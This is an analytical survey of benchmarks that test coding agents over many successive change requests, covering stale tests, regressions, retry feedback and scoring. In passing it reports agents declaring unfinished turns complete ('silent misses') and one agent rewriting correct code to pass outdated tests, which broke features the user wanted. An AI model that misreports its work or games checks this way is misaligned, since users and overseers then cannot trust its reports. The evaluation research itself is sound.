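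The suite also checks that deleted behaviour has gone. Otherwise, an agent could ignore a request to remove subscriptions, leave them in place and still pass. Sobal and colleagues list a test that deleted entities return 404, and in their logs it caught an incomplete rename. An agent had renamed ClimbingRoute to Route, but its server still answered requests to the old `/climbingroute` address with an empty list and a success code instead of a 404. Another agent failed a field-deletion test because its server still checked and stored a pet owner's email address after the user had asked for that field to be removed.

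The formal description doesn't explain how these checks are generated. Its test function compares the server with s(t) alone, and after the deletion s(t) no longer includes subscriptions. A generator that read only s(t) couldn't identify which address should return 404. The software must therefore get the removed names from another source, perhaps the change itself or the previous specification.

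Sobal and colleagues also don't say whether later suites repeat the deletion check. If each suite covers only the deletions of its own turn, an agent could remove subscriptions at turn 10, accidentally bring them back at turn 11 and still pass. But repeating every deletion check forever would wrongly fail an agent if a later request added a new entity with the same name. The generator could avoid both problems by checking all removed names except those that are back in the specification. For a renamed field such as `weight_kg`, they don't describe a check that the old name has stopped working.

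### Retries and feedback

Sobal and colleagues tested seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, on the same 20 scenarios. They ran every model in three harnesses, OpenCode, Mini-SWE and OpenHands, and also ran five of the models in their makers' own harnesses. In total, they tested 26 model-harness combinations across six harnesses.

Without retries, the best combination, GLM-5 in Mini-SWE, passed 6.2 turns on average, and many of the others failed before completing two. Each turn contains five changes, and a single failed test out of 100 or more ends the run.

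Two retries with detailed feedback improved all 26 combinations significantly. The table gives the average number of turns GLM-5 passed, with a dash where there is no figure.

| Condition | OpenCode | Mini-SWE |
|---|---|---|
| No retries | 4.5 | 6.2 |
| Two retries, told only that tests failed | 10.7 | – |
| Two retries with detailed feedback | 57.0 | 15.1 |

The often-quoted 6.2 and 57.0 come from different harnesses. In OpenCode alone, the rise is from 4.5 to 57.0.

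Detailed feedback includes the failed request, the server's response and the response the test required. For example, it may show that the server accepted a batch with no roast level and returned 201, a success code, when the test required 400 or 422, both error codes. Medium feedback gives only the names of the failed tests. Minimal feedback indicates only that there is at least one problem. Going from detailed to minimal feedback cut GLM-5's average in OpenCode from 57.0 turns to 10.7 and Qwen3.5-122B's from 39.4 to 2.8.

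If an agent has the same chance of passing every turn, GLM-5's averages in OpenCode correspond to a chance of about 82% without retries, 91% with minimal feedback and 99% with detailed feedback. If the failures without retries were random slips, two more attempts should have reduced the failure rate from 18% to less than 1%, even with no information about the mistake. With minimal feedback the rate is still about 9%, which suggests that agents usually can't find the mistake unless someone tells them where to look.

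Cuadron and Gupta found that a bare failure message helped less on other tasks. Giving the agent one such message and one repair attempt after each failed request raised the share of completed 20-request chains from 51% to 59%.

The 57.0 figure is for an agent with an almost ideal tester. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that an evaluator may show a retrying agent the hidden test it failed, although in ordinary use the agent would see only public tests. Sobal and colleagues acknowledge that detailed feedback isn't available in most settings. Real users probably fall between the extremes, because they can describe a fault they notice but won't try 100 different requests after every change.

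The stronger models' scores rose with more retries, then levelled off at about five attempts per turn. Retries also determine how much of the cumulative suite an agent faces. An agent that stops after five or six turns never reaches the large suites of turn 20 and later, so runs without retries provide little evidence about long-term maintenance.

Differences between models are less certain than the effect of retries. In OpenCode, GLM-5 leads Qwen3.5-122B by almost 18 turns, but with 20 scenarios even this gap is not statistically significant (p = 0.07). When Sobal and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-122B five times on the same scenarios, the averages stayed within about six or seven turns. These models are also no longer current. By November, Cuadron and Gupta were testing GLM-5.3.

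The tests work with servers written in any programming language because they communicate only over HTTP. The main runs used Python. All seven models had lower averages with Rust, and the drop was significant for four. Sobal and colleagues suspect that the models' training data contained fewer examples of such servers in Rust.

### What went wrong in the servers

A language model read the logs and sorted the failures into types. Sobal and colleagues don't report checking its labels by hand, so the examples are more informative than the counts.

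Many early failures involve data validation, which means refusing bad input and accepting good input. One server had to reject a food item whose category was explicitly empty, but fill in "packaged" if the request left the category out. The agent treated the two cases alike. In another scenario, the user wanted a free-text field for a pet's activity, but the agent allowed only "walk", "play", "feed" and "groom". It kept this restriction through 11 attempts, although the feedback showed the server refusing valid data.

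Agents also often left renames incomplete, omitted statistics endpoints, or left records pointing to something deleted. For example, an agent building a pottery server deleted a glaze recipe but left its identifier in the records of firings that had used it, though the rules required the server to clear that reference. Some tests require precision that few users would miss. One agent failed because it rounded an average to 586.84 when the expected value was 586.8433333333334.

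Sobal and colleagues illustrate the label "regression" with the server that still answered at `/climbingroute`. The agent had left superseded behaviour in place there, but it hadn't broken any function the user still wanted. The labels therefore can't show how many failures a test of only the newest request would have missed.

Regenerating the suite makes that number harder to recover from the logs. With a hand-edited suite, an investigator can look for unchanged old checks that have begun to fail. Here every test is new at every turn, so the investigator has to match tests by name, and a test's name changes when an entity or field in it is renamed. The tests also contain randomly generated values. If those values differ from turn to turn, a test may fail at turn 12 because its new values expose a fault that has been there since turn 5.

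In runs with ten retries, the agents fixed more of their programming mistakes, and problems with the harness became more prominent. OpenCode condenses a conversation when it grows too long and raises an error if the model tries to use a tool during this step. This ended eight of Nemotron Super's 20 scenarios. OpenHands stops an agent that sends the same message four times in a row, and the resulting error ruined 13 of GLM-5's 20 scenarios in that harness. Other agents tried to restart their server with a command that stopped every process whose command line mentioned `server.py`. The harness's own command line contained a prompt that mentioned `server.py`, so these agents shut themselves down. All of these count as failed turns, even though a user might find nothing wrong with the code written up to that point.

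### The price of automatic tests

Once the generator exists, new tests can be produced quickly. Sobal and colleagues estimate in the released software's documentation that the programmatic version takes about 30 seconds per ten turns of a scenario, or five minutes for 100 turns. With a language model filling in the details, the same 100 turns take about 50 minutes.

Running GLM-5 in OpenCode on all 20 scenarios used 4.5 billion input tokens and 7.5 million output tokens. Sobal and colleagues estimate that the same number of tokens would cost about $13,600 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and $22,700 with GPT-5.5 at list prices. Input tokens account for about 99% of each total. They considered this too expensive and tested no closed models. A model that lasted longer than GLM-5 would probably use more tokens and cost more.

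A fixed generator produces the same kinds of test for every entity and field at every turn, whereas a language model that rewrites the tests each time might omit an old requirement because the latest request was about something else. The generator also leaves no stale checks, provided that it and the transition function are both correct. If either is wrong, the error can affect every scenario that uses the feature concerned, while an engineer's mistake in one EvoCode-Bench task stays in that task. Generating more scenarios doesn't help, because they would all contain the same error, and the published standard errors don't allow for it.

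The published material contains a possible example. Some endpoints perform actions, such as submitting an order. The rules given to the agent require code 400 if the order is in the wrong state for the action, and 409 if the state is right but another condition fails, such as when the order's total is zero. Sobal and colleagues reverse the two codes in their description of the tests, and a sample feedback message also gives 400 as the expected code for an order that fails the condition on its total.

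This may only be a slip in the text, since a message from a run shows that the tests accept either status code when the state is wrong. But if the generator did demand 400 for a failed condition, a server that followed the rules would fail as soon as a test reached such an action. The run would end there without retries, but an agent given retries and detailed feedback could read the expected status code, change its correct program to match and continue. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* makes the general point that a wrong expected value can push each revision further from correct behaviour. GLM-5's long runs therefore show that an agent can satisfy the tests, but not that the tests match the rules.

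The software also produces a reference server for every turn, and running the tests against it could expose such errors. Sobal and colleagues don't report the results of such a check. The check would also miss any misunderstanding shared by the server and the tests, because both come from the same specification and code. Someone would still have to compare a sample of the tests with the written rules, but could do so once per type of test instead of once per turn.

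Anyone reusing the software should check its settings. In the documentation, Sobal and colleagues describe an evaluation that gives the agent the tests along with the specification and scores each turn by the share of tests passed, whereas in the paper they hide the tests and count a turn only if all of them pass.

The method also limits what a user can ask for. Every request starts as a formal change, so it is always complete, and the designers have already written rules that settle its consequences. For example, if a Dog entity has a field called `cats` and the user renames Cat to CatSuper, the field keeps its old name. A real user might want the field renamed too, or might not have thought about it. StaminaBench therefore tests whether an agent can carry out a clear change without damaging the rest of the program, but not whether it can tell which earlier requests an unclear one replaces.

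Sobal and colleagues argue that REST servers represent a large part of software engineering. They outline how the same framework could cover a command-line program or an assistant that manages email and a calendar, but they have built only the server version. Each new kind of software would need its own specification format, set of valid changes and test generator. Few existing projects have a complete specification that a computer can read, so a benchmark based on existing projects needs another way to decide which old tests still apply.

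## BOBA-Bench: the developers' own history decides which old tests still count

A project's history shows which old tests still passed after each change. When developers change what a program should do, their new code usually fails the tests for the old behaviour and still passes the rest. Cuadron and Gupta, two researchers at Amazon, use this history in BOBA-Bench, a benchmark in which agents rebuild stretches of the history of 140 open-source Python projects. An old test counts at a given turn only if the developers' own code passes it at the same point.

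### From project history to requests

Developers save their work in commits, each a set of changes to the project's files. The benchmark's software goes through a project's commits from oldest to newest and groups them until the group changes both the program and its tests. It then runs the tests three times before the developers' changes and three times after, to exclude tests that pass only sometimes. If at least one test goes from failing to passing (a fail-to-pass test), the group becomes a turn. Otherwise, the software merges the group with the commits that follow. Twenty consecutive turns form a chain, and the benchmark has 280 chains.

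A language model writes each turn's request from the changed tests, commit messages and related discussions. It isn't given the developers' changes to the program, so it can't copy their solution into the request. Models from three different families then compare the request with its hidden tests. The request enters the benchmark only if all three agree that a competent engineer would know from it what the tests require.

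Most turns are small. The developers' solution changes a median of 73 lines in three files. The projects are small too, and half had at most 424 lines of code when their first chain began.

The agent starts every turn in a new conversation. It sees the current request and the files from the previous turn, but not the earlier requests or the hidden tests. After it submits turn k, a separate container runs the hidden tests for turns 1 to k. The agent isn't told the result or that more requests will follow, and the next turn starts whether or not this one passed. Cuadron and Gupta call a turn a "silent miss" when the agent reports it as finished but the new request's own tests fail.

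Starting each turn in a new conversation makes the task harder because the agent has to infer from the code alone what the user still wants. In earlier runs with one conversation per chain, Claude Fable 5 passed all 20 turns in 65.7% of chains and GPT-6 Astra in 52.1%. With a new conversation for each turn, their first attempts passed every turn without a regression in only 36.4% and 36.1% of chains, respectively. Cuadron and Gupta warn that scores from the two setups aren't interchangeable, so the gap is only a rough sign of how much keeping the conversation helps.

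### The rule for old tests

Let F(k) be the fail-to-pass tests of turn k, P(k) its pass-to-pass tests, and D(k) the developers' code after that turn. The benchmark demands the tests

T(k) = F(k) ∪ P(k) ∪ {x ∈ F(1) ∪ … ∪ F(k − 1) : D(k) passes x}.

The last part contains the tests from earlier turns that the developers' code still passes. Because that code determines which old tests still count, BOBA-Bench needs no machine-readable specification, and nobody has to read the new request to decide which old tests it makes wrong, as the engineers did for EvoCode-Bench.

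By turn 20, the rule excuses 24.5% of the earlier fail-to-pass tests, and 255 of the 280 chains (91%) contain at least one excused test. If the benchmark required code to pass every test so far, the developers' own code would fail on those 255 chains, and so would an agent that faithfully reproduced its behaviour. Stale checks are therefore a routine problem when building long tasks from real projects, even if no request looks like a change of mind.

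The 24.5% probably overstates how often requirements changed. The grader counts a missing test as a failure, so a test that the developers renamed or deleted is also excused, even if the behaviour it checked is still there. At the median turn only one earlier test is excused, but at one turn 2,050 are. The developers more likely reorganized the test suite at that turn than changed 2,050 requirements.

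The grader also runs the tests on the program as the agent received it, to separate new regressions from older failures. It doesn't count an older failure as a regression again, but it doesn't count the turn as complete until the agent fixes that failure. Cuadron and Gupta therefore don't need fail-stop scoring to separate old mistakes from new ones.

### Where the rule can go wrong

The developers' code isn't always a reliable guide to what the user wants. If the developers broke an old function by accident, their code would fail that function's test, and under the rule the agent would no longer have to keep the function working. If they repaired it three turns later, the test would count again, and the agent would need a working version of a function it had been free to break.

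The opposite error can occur when a request replaces a behaviour but the developers' code keeps it. A possible case comes from cleo, a library for building command-line programs. At turn 8, the user asks for three decorators (labels placed above a function) called `command`, `argument` and `option`. A function labelled only with `argument` or `option` must still become a command. At turn 9, the user asks to use all three on the same function, and explains that `argument` and `option` add definitions, while `command` "finalizes registration".

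GPT-5.6 took this to mean that only `command` should register a function. Its program passed the new test but failed two tests from turn 8. Cuadron and Gupta call this a regression, because the new request doesn't mention a label used alone and the developers' code still handles it. But a careful engineer could read the request as GPT-5.6 did, and only 12 of 24 graded attempts across all models passed the turn. If that reading is right, the two old tests are stale, and the developers' code just happens to pass them.

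Outdated tests in the agent's own workspace can also mislead it. Turn 2 of a chain from lkml, a library that writes data to text files, requires a name followed by an opening brace, with no colon between them. Two of the project's original tests still required the colon. The developers' corrected versions are among the hidden tests, and the agent may not edit the visible ones. At turn 4, Fable 5 saw the two outdated tests fail and changed the program to write the colon so that they would pass. This broke behaviour from turns 2 and 3 that the user still wanted.

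The stale checks in this case gave a wrong score and also led the agent to damage a correct program. The other nine models left out the colon on their first attempts, and Fable 5 passed the turn in five of its eight attempts. Cuadron and Gupta don't report how often the workspace contains outdated tests or how many regressions they cause.

A hidden test can also depend on how the developers wrote an earlier feature. Running the tests on the developers' code can't reveal this, because that code has the structure the test needs. Cuadron and Gupta found 14 chains with this problem only after evaluating agents. In each, a model failed a hidden test when it built on its own earlier code but passed the same test when it built on the developers' code. They concluded that the test depended on the developers' implementation and dropped the chain. This was reasonable, but it also removed cases that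 would have counted against agents in their later comparison of agent and human code.

These 14 were the last of 159 chains that Cuadron and Gupta removed from the original 439.

| Reason for removal | Chains |
|---|---|
| Disputed requests, malformed or blocked chains, and regrouping after removals | 42 |
| Unsound repairs to the test environment | 32 |
| Faulty wording, solutions that changed test files, or environments that could not be rebuilt | 27 |
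| Failure of the first check with separate containers for agent and grader | 20 |
| Packaging errors, or developers' changes that did not apply or pass in sequence | 17 |
| Tests that presupposed the developers' implementation | 14 |
| Inconsistent results, slow checks or failure under the final grader | 7 |

In all 280 remaining chains, the developers' code passes the demanded tests at every turn. The tests can therefore be passed, but the requests may not give enough information to pass them. Before the evaluation, two models tried to solve each request starting from the developers' code, and both failed on 20% of the requests now in the benchmark. When agents later reached these requests in a chain, they passed them only 0.9 to 3.6 percentage points less often than the others, so most of them are probably hard but do give enough information.

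More direct evidence of faulty tests comes from a review of failures by two language models. The first examined all 4,787 turns with a new failure in the first attempts, and the second investigated 1,733 of them by running the code. The second model attributed 795 failures, or 17% of the 4,787, to a test that was stricter than the request or conflicted with it. No person checked these labels, and in an earlier comparison two model judges chose the same label in only 55% of cases. In nearly all of the 1,733 cases, another attempt passed the same turn, so the tests were possible to pass. They may still have been unfair, because an agent can satisfy an unstated requirement by luck.

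Cuadron and Gupta have planned a human review of 80 turns from 66 chains. The sample includes 18 turns whose requests seem to contradict tests from earlier turns, 30 that neither model solved in the trials, 20 that were the first failure in a chain no model completed, and 12 controls. Two people will judge each turn without seeing the developers' code or the agents' results, and a third will settle disagreements. Most of these turns were chosen because they look suspicious, so the sample's raw error rate won't match the whole benchmark's. The results aren't out yet.

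### Completion with and without mistakes along the way

A chain counts as complete if the program passes all demanded tests after turn 20, even if it failed some earlier. Strict completion also requires that every turn pass when the agent submits it and that no passing test later break. Cuadron and Gupta tested ten models, giving each eight attempts at every chain. The table shows six of the models. The first three columns are averages over the eight attempts, and the last covers only the first attempt.

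| Model | Completion | Strict completion | Attempts with a regression | Turns passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | 55.8% | 22.9% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61.6% | 50.5% | 28.1% | 80.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.2% | 38.7% | 35.1% | 75.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.2% | 39.8% | 30.1% | 73.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 33.7% | 42.8% | 68.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.2% | 27.5% | 42.4% | 66.2% |

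Completion averages 51% across the ten models, and strict completion averages just under 40%. The difference comes from mistakes that agents repair by turn 20, usually without knowing they had made them. Differences between neighbouring models are less certain, since Opus 5.5 leads Opus 5 only narrowly and the seven models between Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 mostly have scores too close to rank.

The code is public, and nearly all of it is older than the models' training cutoffs. When Cuadron and Gupta gave the models the start of a developer's change and asked for the rest, three Claude models, including Opus 5.5, reproduced 14% to 19% of the samples almost word for word. These models didn't complete measurably more chains from the projects they had memorized, but the margins of error don't rule out an effect of several points.

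### Small failure rates over twenty turns

Cuadron and Gupta report that agents complete 95% of requests taken one at a time but only 51% of chains. If an agent passes each turn with probability 0.95, independently of the others, it passes 20 in a row with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36%. A large drop from single requests to chains therefore doesn't by itself show that agents get worse as they go.

If an agent that has passed every previous turn has a constant chance h of failing the next one, its chance of passing all 20 turns is (1 − h)²⁰. In BOBA-Bench, h is about 3% for the best model and 6% for the worst, which gives 54% and 29%. Measured strict completion on the first attempt ranges from 55.7% to 27.5%. With unrounded rates, the formula overestimates every model's strict score by at most 2.9 points.

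The close fit indicates that first failures are spread fairly evenly over the 20 turns, but it isn't an independent prediction, because h comes from the same runs as the strict score. For every model, h is at least as high in the last five turns as in the first five, even though the hardest chains tend to fail early and drop out of the calculation, which should lower h in later turns. Later turns may therefore be harder than early ones for an agent that hasn't yet failed.

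The last column of the results table gives the share of turns that agents pass within chains, which ranges from 66% to 84%. This is a different measure from the 95%, because a turn counts as failed as long as any older mistake remains. Across the ten models, the agent introduced a new failure in only 8.6% of turns. In another 18.3%, nothing new failed, but an earlier failure remained. Most of the drop from 95% therefore comes from counting the same unrepaired mistakes again at later turns.

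### Tests from earlier turns

Cuadron and Gupta's logs show what share of failures a verifier would miss if it checked only the newest request, a figure missing for EvoCode-Bench. In 24.1% of turns with a new failure, the program passed all the new request's tests and failed only older ones. Among the first failures in a chain, the share was 38.5%.

Running the original project's tests as well would have caught only some of these regressions. Of the failed turns that a model judge labelled as regressions, 1,251 broke a test that had previously passed. Of these, 1,111 broke at least one test from an earlier turn of the same chain, and only 126 broke tests from the original project alone. When a chain's first failure broke an earlier turn's work, the most recent turn affected was a median of three turns back, and sometimes much further.

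On average, only 42 of the 102 tests demanded at a turn are fail-to-pass tests from earlier in the chain, so their number alone doesn't explain this. A likelier reason is that the agent can see and run the project's original tests before it submits, but can't see the hidden tests for what it built itself. The result depends on hiding those tests, and an agent that wrote good tests of its own and kept them from turn to turn might break less.

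The tests agents run before submitting give little protection against failure. Agents ran tests in 97% of turns, but submissions that followed a passing run still failed 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% of all submissions. Agents mostly test what they have just written, and if they misunderstand the request, their tests can be wrong in the same way.

Tests that break usually stay broken. Of 12,401 tests that failed at some point, only 27% passed again at a later turn. Of the 1,697 chains in which something failed, 360 passed everything after turn 20. Fail-stop scoring would give no credit for later repairs and would not show how rare they are.

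### Building on an unnoticed mistake

Cuadron and Gupta argue that an agent's main problem is building on mistakes it hasn't noticed, and that its code is otherwise nearly as good a base as the developers' code. This can't explain the low strict scores, because an agent loses strict completion at its first failure. By definition, its program has passed everything up to that point, so unnoticed mistakes can only affect what happens afterwards.

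The comparison of verified agent code with human code, which found an average difference of only 1 point, also has a selection problem. To produce the agent code, each model retried every request until its work passed, and Cuadron and Gupta could compare only the stretches where it succeeded. The 14 removed chains would probably also have made the agents' code look worse. The finding is therefore strongest for work that agents can finish, given enough retries and a reliable verifier.

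One version of this experiment included the tests for earlier turns in the workspace. For the two models with comparable runs, this raised success on the next request by 4 to 5 points, whether the code was their own or the developers'. The visible tests may have helped the agents avoid regressions, but they also revealed names and conventions that later hidden tests relied on.

To measure the effect of an unnoticed mistake, Cuadron and Gupta selected turns that agents had wrongly reported as finished and gave the same agents the next request. They counted only failures of the new request's own tests, so the old mistake wouldn't be counted twice. The first two columns of the table compare how often agents failed after these mistakes and after verified work. Because the requests that come after a mistake may be harder, the last column shows how often the same model failed the same requests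 on the developers' code.

| Model | Failed after verified work | Failed after an unnoticed mistake | Same requests, developers' code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.8% | 21.8% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.3% | 28.5% | 13.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 9.6% | 25.0% | 5.6% |

For Fable 5, about half of the increase comes from harder requests, and the remaining 8.7 points could be chance. The effect is clearer for GPT-6 Astra, at 15.0 points, and for Kimi K3, at 19.4 points. Fable 5 and Kimi K3 used different settings on the developers' code, which makes their comparisons less exact. A mistake left in the program makes the next request harder, but by less than the simple comparison with verified work suggests.

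In these continued runs, the odds of failing a request's own tests rose by a factor of 1.7 to 2.3 with each additional mistake still in the program. Chains with many mistakes are also likely to be difficult ones, so this factor doesn't measure the damage each mistake does.

### One message that verification failed

A verifier can also prompt repairs during a task. In another experiment, after each turn except the last, the agent got one extra session to repair the program if any test from the turns so far was failing. In this session, a new conversation, the agent saw the same request again and a message that verification had failed, with no details.

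Average completion rose from 51% to 59%, with gains of 1.1 to 22.1 points depending on the model. The share of newly failing tests that passed again after the next turn was 8% to 30% without the message and 28% to 60% with it, also depending on the model. Strict completion barely changed, because repairs don't count toward it.

The extra session also raised the share of chains with a regression for every model, by 3.2 to 8.9 percentage points, although the increase was statistically clear for only four of the ten. Cuadron and Gupta attribute this to the new conversation, in which the agent has to work out what it wrote before it can fix it. The repairs added 47 to 294 model calls per chain.

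In experiments that kept a single conversation, requests that followed a successful repair failed about as rarely as those that followed verified work. Agents probably repair easier mistakes more often, so this doesn't prove that a repair removes all the harm. Naming the failed tests raised the share of repaired mistakes from about 30% to 46% for GPT-5.6 and 47% for Kimi K3, roughly the same as three rounds of the bare message.

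A verifier with stale checks would also send this message to agents whose work is correct. Cuadron and Gupta simulated such false alarms by rejecting correct submissions at random in 100 chains, again with one conversation per chain.

| Model | No verifier | No false alarms | One correct turn in ten rejected | Half of correct turns rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 44% | 60% | 58% | 47% |
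| GPT-6 Astra | 49% | 64% | 64% | 53% |

The table shows the share of chains in which every turn passed, with one repair allowed. About 98% of the unnecessary repairs left the program correct, so occasional false alarms did little harm. Stale checks could do more harm, because they reject the same correct behaviour turn after turn. With detailed feedback like StaminaBench's, the agent may bring back the superseded behaviour, as Fable 5 did with the colon.

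The check is cheap once the tests exist. The median run takes 16 to 17 seconds, and Cuadron and Gupta estimate the computing cost at about a tenth of a cent. By comparison, a 20-turn chain in their earlier single-conversation runs cost an average of $9 to $22 in model use. The estimate for the check excludes building and maintaining the tests, which is the expensive part of designs that rely on engineers.

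### Other ways to use a project's history

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), first called EvoClaw, also uses each project's history to choose the tests. It groups related commits from seven projects into 98 larger tasks, called milestones. As in SWE-bench, the agent must pass each milestone's fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests, so a test that the developers' change breaks can't count against the agent. No more than 0.026% of tests break this way. Deng and colleagues take the low figure as a sign that the developers' changes caused no unintended regressions, but they don't investigate whether the exceptions reflect changed requirements.

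Their score also differs from a simple pass or fail. Recall is the share of fail-to-pass tests that the agent fixes. Precision compares the number of tests it fixes with the number it breaks:

precision = (fixed + 1) / (fixed + broken + 1).

The score for a milestone is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). A milestone has an average of 17 fail-to-pass tests and 6,218 pass-to-pass tests. An agent that fixes all 17 but breaks 17 of the pass-to-pass tests gets a precision of 51% and a score of 68%, even though more than 99% of the old tests still pass.

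The best agent, using Claude Opus 4.6, scored 38.03% when it built on its own work, while scores on isolated milestones exceeded 80%. Deng and colleagues conclude that agents can still add features late in a project but can't stop regressions from accumulating. Some of the drop probably comes from counting the same failure more than once, as with the turns passed in BOBA-Bench. The lists of pass-to-pass tests come from the developers' code, so a test that the agent broke at the second milestone and never repaired can lower its precision again at the tenth. When Deng and colleagues traced Opus 4.6's errors, they found that inherited failures made up a growing share at later milestones.

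*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu et al., 2026) avoids obsolete tests by taking the whole suite from a later version of the project, which excludes any tests the developers had dropped by then. The original benchmark has 100 tasks, and *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026) used a published release with 226. Each task runs for up to 20 turns. In each turn, one agent reads the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, and a second agent changes the program. Most of the 20 models tested avoided regressions in fewer than a quarter of the tasks, and only two models, both Claude Opus, did so in more than half.

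The test suite stays the same throughout a task, so a test that fails after passing always indicates a regression, not a change in what the user wants. However, the tests aren't hidden, and the agents work towards a fixed goal. Chen and colleagues can therefore measure how often an agent breaks its own earlier work, but not whether it can remove behaviour that was correct a few turns earlier and is no longer wanted.

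## FeatureLoop: requirements that are added and never withdrawn

SWE-CI keeps old tests valid by fixing the whole suite in advance and letting the agents see it. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* describes FeatureLoop, an October 2026 benchmark from a team at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Tencent. FeatureLoop hides its tests, but no request contradicts an earlier one, so every check stays valid until the task ends and nobody has to decide which ones to retire.

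### A set that only grows

FeatureLoop divides what the user wants into requirement groups, each consisting of a few related behaviours. Later requests never supersede a group, so S(t) drops out of the earlier rule for the active set A(t). Only the newly introduced groups, N(t), change it:

A(t) = A(t − 1) ∪ N(t), with A(0) empty.

Each turn adds at least one group, so A(1) ⊂ A(2) ⊂ … ⊂ A(K), where K is the last turn.

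Let Z(g, W) be 1 if the program in workspace W passes the checks for group g, and 0 otherwise. Let b(W) be 1 if the program also passes the baseline suite, which tests what the original project could already do. Then

P(t, W) = 1 if Z(g, W) = 1 for every g in A(t), and 0 otherwise,

C(t, W) = b(W) × P(t, W).

P indicates whether everything the user has asked for so far works, and C indicates whether both that and the project's original functions work. An agent completes a task if C(K, W) = 1 for its final workspace.

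### Six requests for a drawing program

One task concerns Excalidraw, a program for drawing diagrams in a browser. The team combined five public requests from its users into six turns.

| Turn | What the user asks for | What must work from then on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A "Grow" menu | A selected shape offers to create a connected shape or change its own type; the old menu entries stay |
| 2 | Connected shapes | The program adds one shape and one arrow attached at both ends, and both survive saving and reloading |
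| 3 | Rerouting | The arrow bends and follows both shapes when the user drags them; hand-drawn arrows don't change |
| 4 | Conversion | A shape changes type but keeps its text, style and arrows |
| 5 | Blur | Two kinds of blur appear on the screen and in exported images |
| 6 | Clipping | A shape cuts the content above it to its own outline, together with blur and connected shapes |

Clipping builds on connected shapes and blur but doesn't depend on rerouting, which the verifier still checks at turn 6. If an agent changes the drawing code for clipping and the arrows stop following dragged shapes, a test of clipping alone could pass even though P is 0.

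The user may return to the agent with two kinds of feedback. Evolution feedback adds a requirement, such as asking for arrows that reroute. Completion feedback reports that the agent hasn't finished something the user already asked for, such as when an arrow stays in its old position after that request. A turn can include up to two such corrections. Before each new request, the evaluation software tests whether the behaviour already works and leaves out any part that does.

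### Separate authors for tests and solutions

Language models wrote most of the material, and people reviewed it. For each task, the models first produced a behavioural specification from at least two public requests. One model then wrote the tests from this specification without seeing any solution, and another wrote a reference solution without seeing the tests. By default, the two models came from different families. This separation prevents the tests from copying the reference solution's function names or file layout, a fault that lost BOBA-Bench 14 chains. But a mistake in the specification can still carry over into both the tests and the solution.

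The reference solution has a saved state R(t) for every turn. For each group g introduced at turn t, the checks must satisfy

Z(g, R(t − 1)) = 0, and Z(g, R(j)) = 1 for every j ≥ t.

The new checks must therefore fail on the previous reference state, which shows that they detect something new. They must also pass on the new state and all later ones, which shows that at least one program can satisfy the old and new requests together. That would be impossible if turn 5 contradicted turn 2.

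Neither condition guarantees thorough checks. A check that only looked for a blur button would fail before turn 5 and pass afterwards, even if the button did nothing. For some tasks, the team also ran the checks on deliberately faulty programs, which can reveal a missing check, and on other correct programs, which can reveal a check that is too strict. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* doesn't give the number of these programs or the results.

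Four models then tried all 123 candidate tasks, and reviewers used the models' failures to find faulty tasks. People also ran the reference solution at every turn and compared the tests with the requests. The final benchmark has 61 tasks from 34 projects, with 207 turns and 209 requirement groups. Of these groups, 120 have only one check, though a single check can contain many assertions. Only 17 tasks have five or more turns, and 33 have two, so an agent has few chances to break earlier work.

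### Everything upfront or one request at a time

The team tested 12 models, all released or updated between July and September 2026, in the same harness, Claude Code. Each model attempted each task under three conditions, for a total of 2,196 runs. In the first, the agent received the full specification upfront and had one session to implement it. In the second, it received requests in stages and kept its files and conversation from turn to turn, but was not told about its mistakes. In the third, it also received corrections.

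| How the user delegates the task | Tasks completed | Tokens per run | Tokens per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything stated upfront | 295 of 732 (40.3%) | 6.9 million | 17.0 million |
| Staged requests | 378 of 732 (51.6%) | 12.1 million | 23.4 million |
| Staged requests with corrections | 469 of 732 (64.1%) | 17.8 million | 27.8 million |

All 12 models completed more tasks with staged requests than with everything stated upfront, by 5 to 20 percentage points. But staged requests also make the agent return to its code several times and do more work, so this result doesn't mean that users should hold back requirements. GPT-6 Astra used 1.6 million tokens per run with everything stated upfront and 8.2 million with staged requests. The experiment didn't include a fairer comparison, which would give the agent the full specification and then ask it to check its work as often as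 the other agent gets a new request.

The benefit of corrections is also less direct than the table suggests, because each condition used separate runs. In 119 cases, a model completed a task with corrections available but failed it without them, and in 28 cases the reverse happened. In 57 of the 119 cases, the agent never received a correction, so its success must have had some other cause. The net gain of 12.4 points is still clearly above zero, with a 95% interval of 8.3 to 17.1.

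### What a test of the newest request would miss

The next table covers the runs with corrections. Every row except the last counts requirement groups separately in each run, so the same group can be counted up to 12 times, once per model.

| What happened | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The newest requirement worked after the agent's first response | 1,078 of 1,533 | 70.3% |
| It worked, but another stated requirement didn't | 136 of those 1,078 | 12.6% |
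| A newly requested behaviour failed at first but worked within two corrections | 91 of 455 | 20.0% |
| It then worked, but another stated requirement didn't | 19 of those 91 | 20.9% |
| A requirement that had passed failed a later check | 73 of 642 | 11.4% |
| A failed turn met all stated requirements within two corrections | 113 of 733 | 15.4% |

After the first response, something the user had asked for was not working in 591 cases. A per-turn test would have reported success in 136 of them (23%), because only another requirement failed. This share is close to BOBA-Bench's 24.1%, but BOBA-Bench counts only turns with a new failure, while FeatureLoop's 136 cases include requirements that had never worked.

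The 20.9% figure is based on only 19 cases. If the repairs are independent, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 30%. Even so, a user who stops checking once a reported fault is gone will sometimes accept a program that still fails an earlier request.

The 11.4% figure is the best measure of regressions. It covers requirements that passed at least once and that the verifier checked again at a later turn. A requirement counts as retained only if it passes every later check. Because no requirements are superseded, a failure can't mean that the user changed their mind.

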